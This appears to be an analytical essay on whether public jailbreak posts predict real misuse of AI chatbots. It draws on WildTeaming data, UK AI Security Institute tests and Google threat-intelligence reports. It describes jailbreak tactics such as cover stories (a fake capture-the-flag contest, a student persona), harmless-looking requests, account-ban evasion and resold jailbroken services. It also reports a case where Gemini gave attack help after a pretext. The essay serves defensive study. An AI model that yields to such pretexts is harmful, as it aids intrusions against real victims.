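Attacks on agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser, are missing for a similar reason. Shen et al. and Gasmi et al. each sent prompts to a chatbot and judged its text replies. Such a test can't show whether a method makes an agent misuse a tool, because the chatbot has no tools to misuse. Competitions can fill some of this gap. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran one in which members of the public attacked agents, and kept the attempts for research.

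### Posts compared with real conversations

Conversation logs can show some attacks that forum posts leave out. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the study that produced the WildJailbreak dataset, searched two large public sets of conversations for jailbreak tactics. A tactic is one trick within a prompt, such as giving the model a role, and most jailbreaks combine several.

The researchers started with single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged. To remove plain harmful requests, they sent the messages to a model with light safety training and kept those that still drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the messages for these tactics and for new ones, and software grouped tactics with similar definitions. The researchers did the same with other sources, including 666 posted jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues'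 collection:

| Source | Prompts | Tactics found | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| Posted jailbreaks | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 6.57 |
| PAIR, a program that writes attacks | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 4.64 |

The conversations contained 11 times as many distinct tactics as the posted jailbreaks, but also 25 times as many prompts. The study presents the higher tactic count as evidence that the conversations were more varied, although a posted jailbreak used slightly more tactics on average. A fair comparison would count the distinct tactics in 666 messages drawn at random from the conversations, to match the number of posted jailbreaks.

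One set of conversations had 2,526 distinct tactics and the other had 3,903. Together they had 5,688, so only about 740 seem to have appeared in both. With so little overlap between two sources of this size, a third would probably contain many tactics that neither has. Some of the variety may be artificial, though, because GPT-4 could describe one tactic in two ways and the software might then count it twice.

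The study also trained several versions of a small Llama 2 model on different data and attacked them. These are some of the attack success rates (ASR):

| Safety data used in training | Posted jailbreaks | Attacks built from tactics in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Existing public datasets, including posted jailbreaks | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Training on public datasets that included posted jailbreaks more than halved the success of those jailbreaks but hardly helped against the other attacks. Training on WildJailbreak, whose prompts use tactics from the conversations, worked better, even against posted jailbreaks. This is the study's best evidence that posts cover too narrow a range of attacks for training.

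The comparison still exaggerates the difference. The same process generated WildJailbreak's training prompts and the attacks in the last column, so the 1.7% is unsurprising. The researchers also suspect that the older datasets did badly partly because their makers designed them for a different kind of training. Like the forum collections, WildTeaming left out long conversations, along with any jailbreak that the moderation software failed to flag.

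### Attacks that experts find and keep private

When testers at the UK AI Security Institute find a universal jailbreak, they report it to the developer and help fix it, as Davies describes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and for Anthropic's classifiers. The institute publishes how long an attack took to develop, so outsiders know the attack exists but can't use it.

Two of its tests on biological misuse, using models released six months apart, show how quickly public information can stop being enough. For the first model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For the second, the work took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which the developer could not have read about beforehand because it did not exist until the testers developed it. Public posts are therefore likely to be least informative on the subjects a developer defends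 best.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found more attacks that public posts fail to show. In February, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

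These results don't show that criminals have similar attacks. The testers are specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something like the second biology jailbreak. But if someone with comparable skill kept a similar jailbreak secret, the developer wouldn't see it on Reddit, just as it didn't see the institute's there.

### Why posts are still worth reading

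Most people who want a jailbreak don't have the seven hours or the skill to develop one, so they copy one they can find. Developers can find the same jailbreaks in the same places, for little more than the cost of having someone read the posts. The posts leave out the best attacks, but that matters less if the aim is to stop the attacks most people will try.

Some developers have not yet dealt with even the public attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Such a developer would gain more from testing its model against the jailbreaks already on GitHub than from searching for unpublished ones.

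Posts can also give early warning. In JailbreakHub, new clusters reached the prompt websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit and Discord, so a developer watching those platforms had about three weeks' warning. One of those websites, AIPRM, had about a million users, many of whom had probably never visited a jailbreak forum. Gasmi and colleagues claim more generally that attacks often circulate in online communities weeks or months before formal security tests include them, with DAN as their main example. The warning is shorter when a jailbreak starts on a website, and it may never come when people on a closed server keep the jailbreak to themselves.

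Suppose 1,000 people try to get the soup recipe out of the food company's chatbot. If 950 paste the same prompt from Reddit and 50 use one from a closed server, blocking the Reddit prompt stops 95% of them, at least until they find another. That is a good result if the company mainly wants to avoid embarrassing screenshots, but not if a rival soup maker is among the other 50, because the rival needs to get the recipe only once.

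## Do people who do harm with AI use publicly posted jailbreaks?

Some do, but rarely in the cases that Google has described in detail. Most of those cases involved a cover story, a request that looked harmless, or no jailbreak at all. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks criminals and government-backed hackers, published at least six reports on the misuse of AI between January 2025 and November 2026. Several of them describe what the attackers asked for and how Google's model, Gemini, responded.

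### Pasted prompts that failed

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) examined how government-backed groups had used the Gemini web app. It described a "handful" of cases in which someone had pasted in a publicly available jailbreak and changed only the last instruction, for example to ask for ransomware. Google reported that every attempt failed. The report included an example of such a jailbreak from Pliny's GitHub collection, but didn't say that the attackers had used that one.

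Google described one group's attempts in more detail. The group pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and added coding tasks. Gemini wrote code to convert text from one format to another, but refused when the group asked for the same code in a different programming language. The group then tried another public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding a website with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group gave up. The code Gemini did write was routine, and Gemini might well have written it without a jailbreak.

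Other attackers reworded or resent refused requests, also without success. Fortune (2025), reporting on the same investigation, noted that attempts to get around the safeguards were less common than ordinary uses such as research.

Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly for tasks that needed no jailbreak because no safeguard would block them. They fixed code, translated documents and researched publicly known software flaws. North Korean groups drafted cover letters, probably to help their agents get remote jobs at Western companies. Much online fraud probably doesn't need a jailbreak either, including that of the fake dating agency whose accounts OpenAI banned, since a friendly message looks the same whoever asks for it.

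### Cover stories

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a different approach. A China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system it had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, in which security enthusiasts break into practice systems, and Gemini gave the group information it could use in the attack. The group used the same story in later requests about phishing and breaking into particular software.

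An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, also ran into refusals and claimed to be a student with a final project or the author of an article on cybersecurity. Google doesn't make clear how much this helped them. It reports that the group also asked Gemini to work on a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which a developer wouldn't have found on a forum and which helped Google disrupt the whole operation.

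A cover story that works is also a jailbreak, but it is much harder to block than a jailbreak prompt posted on GitHub. Google pointed out that the requests about the contest would have been harmless if a real contestant had sent them. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell the group from a real contestant, and one that blocked every mention of a contest would shut out students and security professionals. Google closed the group's accounts and strengthened its classifiers and the model, but it didn't say how many genuine contestants they now refuse.

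Attackers were still using cover stories in 2026. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool while it looked for weaknesses in specific American targets. The May edition describes a group called UNC2814 that told Gemini to act as a security expert examining router software. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking".

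It isn't always clear that such a role is meant to get past a safeguard. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on the edition of September 2026, Iranian propagandists told models to write as energy market analysts or experts in psychological warfare. Many ordinary users assign roles like these hoping for better answers, and the propagandists may have had the same reason.

### Requests that look harmless

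Some attackers avoid refusals by never asking for anything that sounds harmful. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed HONESTCUE, malware that sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program and then runs that program to download more malware. Google judged that the request was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

In another campaign, attackers got several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to write what looked like ordinary advice on fixing a computer, with a harmful command among the steps. They then used the chatbots' sharing feature to send victims a link to the conversation. The attackers used chatbots so that the advice would appear on a website the victims trusted.

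PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, gives Gemini a harmless role and a task that looks harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it prompts Gemini to work out the positions of buttons on a screen, then uses the answers to operate the victim's phone. There is little reason for a model to refuse a prompt that appears to contain only a geometry problem.

Attackers may also send many requests to work at a larger scale. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google presents this as a way to do more work, and doesn't suggest that the group was splitting up a forbidden request to hide it.

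For many groups, Google mentions no jailbreak. Its February report names seven groups that misused Gemini, and APT31 is the only one it describes using a cover story. Another group, UNC795, made requests that broke the rules, and Gemini refused them. The other five did research, wrote code or prepared phishing messages. Some of them may have used a jailbreak that Google did not report, but much of what they wanted was work that Gemini does for anyone.

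### Getting around bans

A cover story only helps an attacker who still has access to a model. In 2026, Google wrote more in its reports about how attackers keep that access, and they did use public material for this. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try a script from GitHub that automatically opens paid accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used public software that spreads traffic across many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

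Attackers also buy other people's access to AI models. SecurityBrief, which covered the September report, writes that demand for stolen Gemini and Claude accounts had risen sharply and average prices had more than doubled during the year. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that the November edition also describes the resale of unauthorised access. Other attackers avoid the developers' services by running open-weight models. According to IT-Administrator's German report *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a China-linked group broke into North American research institutions and set up such models on the institutions' cloud computers.

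GitHub also hosts material that makes a model more useful to attackers without bypassing its safeguards. Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains records of more than 85,000 software flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty site collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on helps Claude spot similar flaws in new code. A developer that searched GitHub only for jailbreak prompts would have missed both this add-on and the account tools.

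### Criminal services built on other companies' models

Criminals who don't want to write prompts can pay for a service that does it for them. *Malla* (2024), an academic study of these services, describes how they work. The provider builds the service on either a public model, which it misuses through the API, or an uncensored model that anyone can download. Customers find the service through the provider's advertisements, pay on a storefront, and then type their requests into an ordinary-looking chat window or connect their own software. The study concentrates on services that write malware, phishing emails and scam web pages.

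If the provider uses a jailbreak, the customers may never see it, so one exploit could serve hundreds of people who have never visited a jailbreak forum. If the developer blocked that exploit or closed the provider's accounts, it would interrupt all of them at once.

Sellers have an incentive to hide what they are selling. Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and closed the accounts involved. In its summary, Google describes the underlying models as jailbroken, but it doesn't say in the report what the jailbreak was or whether the seller had copied it.

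The security company SlashNext had reached a similar conclusion about earlier services. It found that most of them, with the exception of one called WormGPT, only connected customers to jailbroken public chatbots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends*. The article also mentions a prominent jailbreak called "Anarchy". If this is the same "Anarchy" that Discord users had asked each other to keep quiet about, the trade press had learned of it anyway.

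These services resemble ordinary software businesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group found free versions with advertisements and subscriptions that added features such as image generation. Nearly every notable tool promised help with phishing. The group learned this by tracking posts and advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums. This is direct evidence that Google reads at least some of what people post about misusing AI, but it doesn't show how closely the company follows hobbyists on Discord.

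### From a tutorial to a product in 82 days

In one case from 2026, developers might have learned of jailbreaks from a public post well before the harm occurred. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security vendor Cato Networks researched a user of a Russian-language forum who called himself Trim. On 31 March, Trim posted a tutorial with six methods for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. One method used harmless questions to establish a professional cover story before making the harmful request. On 21 June, he offered AI Pentest Checker for sale on the same forum. The tool looks for weaknesses in websites and has the jailbreaks built in.

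Trim said he had bought access to Claude for $4 from a reseller on Telegram, where Open Measures also found people selling jailbreaks. His tool ran 14 conventional scanning programs, used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious flaws, and used a Chinese model, GLM-5, to write reports on how to exploit them. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and promised a report on any website in under ten minutes.

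It's hard to tell how well the jailbreaks worked. Trim claimed that one of them succeeded 90% of the time, but he had something to sell. Another forum user confirmed his methods. However, the tutorial recommended three other models in case Claude still refused, and the 14 scanners could have found plenty of flaws without Claude. Cato also has a reason to make the threat look serious. It emphasized Trim's claim to have used a leaked system prompt from Fable 5, and argued that knowing the exact wording helps an attacker work around each rule. But Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a leaked one is probably less of an advantage than Cato suggests.

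Anthropic had 82 days between the tutorial and the product to find the post, test the six methods and begin to block them. It is not known whether anyone did. Anthropic's vendors may well search forums like this one, but the company had asked them to look for material that helps with chemical or biological weapons, so they might have ignored a tutorial on website hacking.

### How many cases could public posts have warned of?

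Google's reports allow a rough count. They describe eight cases in enough detail to show how a particular attacker tried to get past a model's safeguards, or avoid setting them off:

| Report | Attacker | Method | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A government-backed group | Public jailbreaks | No |
| November 2025 | A China-linked group | Cover story: hacking contest | Yes |
| November 2025 | TEMP.Zagros | Cover story: student or author | Unclear |
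| February 2026 | APT31 | Cover story: security researcher | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Makers of HONESTCUE | Harmless-looking request | Yes |
| February 2026 | Senders of false computer advice | Harmless-looking request | Yes |
| May 2026 | UNC2814 | Role: security expert | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Makers of PROMPTSPY | Harmless role and task | Apparently |

Only one of the eight (12.5%) used jailbreaks that a developer could have read in public beforehand, and those jailbreaks failed. None of the attempts known to have worked used a jailbreak that was already public. Including Trim raises the count to two of nine (22%).

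These percentages could easily change. The first row stands for a "handful" of similar cases. If there were five and each counted separately, the share would be five out of 12, or 42%, although all five would be failures. Including the groups for which Google mentions no jailbreak would lower the share. The count also leaves out cases from Anthropic and OpenAI, such as the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The mix of methods could be quite different in other companies' cases, because Google's are nearly all about hacking, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

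Google could still have learned from public posts that cover stories were coming. Most of the jailbreaks posted in 2023 involved some kind of pretending, so anyone who had read them would have expected an attacker to pose as a student. But Google would have learned only about this type of attack and would not have found any particular text to block.

### Which attackers get caught

The count covers only people whom Google caught and chose to write about. Suppose 100 people try to steal the food company's soup recipe. Twenty paste in a famous jailbreak, and the company catches 18 of them because its classifier recognises the text. The other 80 invent cover stories, and the company catches eight of them. Public jailbreaks would account for 18 of the 26 known cases (69%) but only 20% of the attempts. If detection works like this, the true share of attackers who use public jailbreaks is even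 lower than the share in the reports.

Google's method reduces this bias for government-backed groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks these groups through the servers and other infrastructure they use, and it matches that information with activity on Gemini. An investigator who finds a group this way can read all its requests, including those that no classifier flagged. The method misses groups that Google doesn't know about, and it can't show what any group types into another company's model.

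Other biases work in the opposite direction and lead to public jailbreaks being undercounted. A classifier may block a pasted jailbreak within a second, and nobody has much reason to investigate a failed attempt by an unknown user. Google was also looking for new techniques, so its investigators would write more about an unusual cover story than about another copy of DAN. A developer might also prefer not to disclose that a prompt anyone could find on GitHub had helped a criminal.

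Government-backed hackers are also unusual users, so reports about espionage would not show how often other people copy posted jailbreaks. These hackers have time to try another pretext when the first one fails, and many can check the code a model writes. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to copy whatever a forum recommends, as the people who made the fake images of Taylor Swift did.

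A developer could measure how often people who do harm with AI use public jailbreaks much better than an outsider can. It could take random samples of the conversations in which its model gave harmful help and of the attempts it blocked, then compare the users' messages with the public collections, counting near-copies as matches. It could publish the percentage that matched in each group without revealing any prompts.
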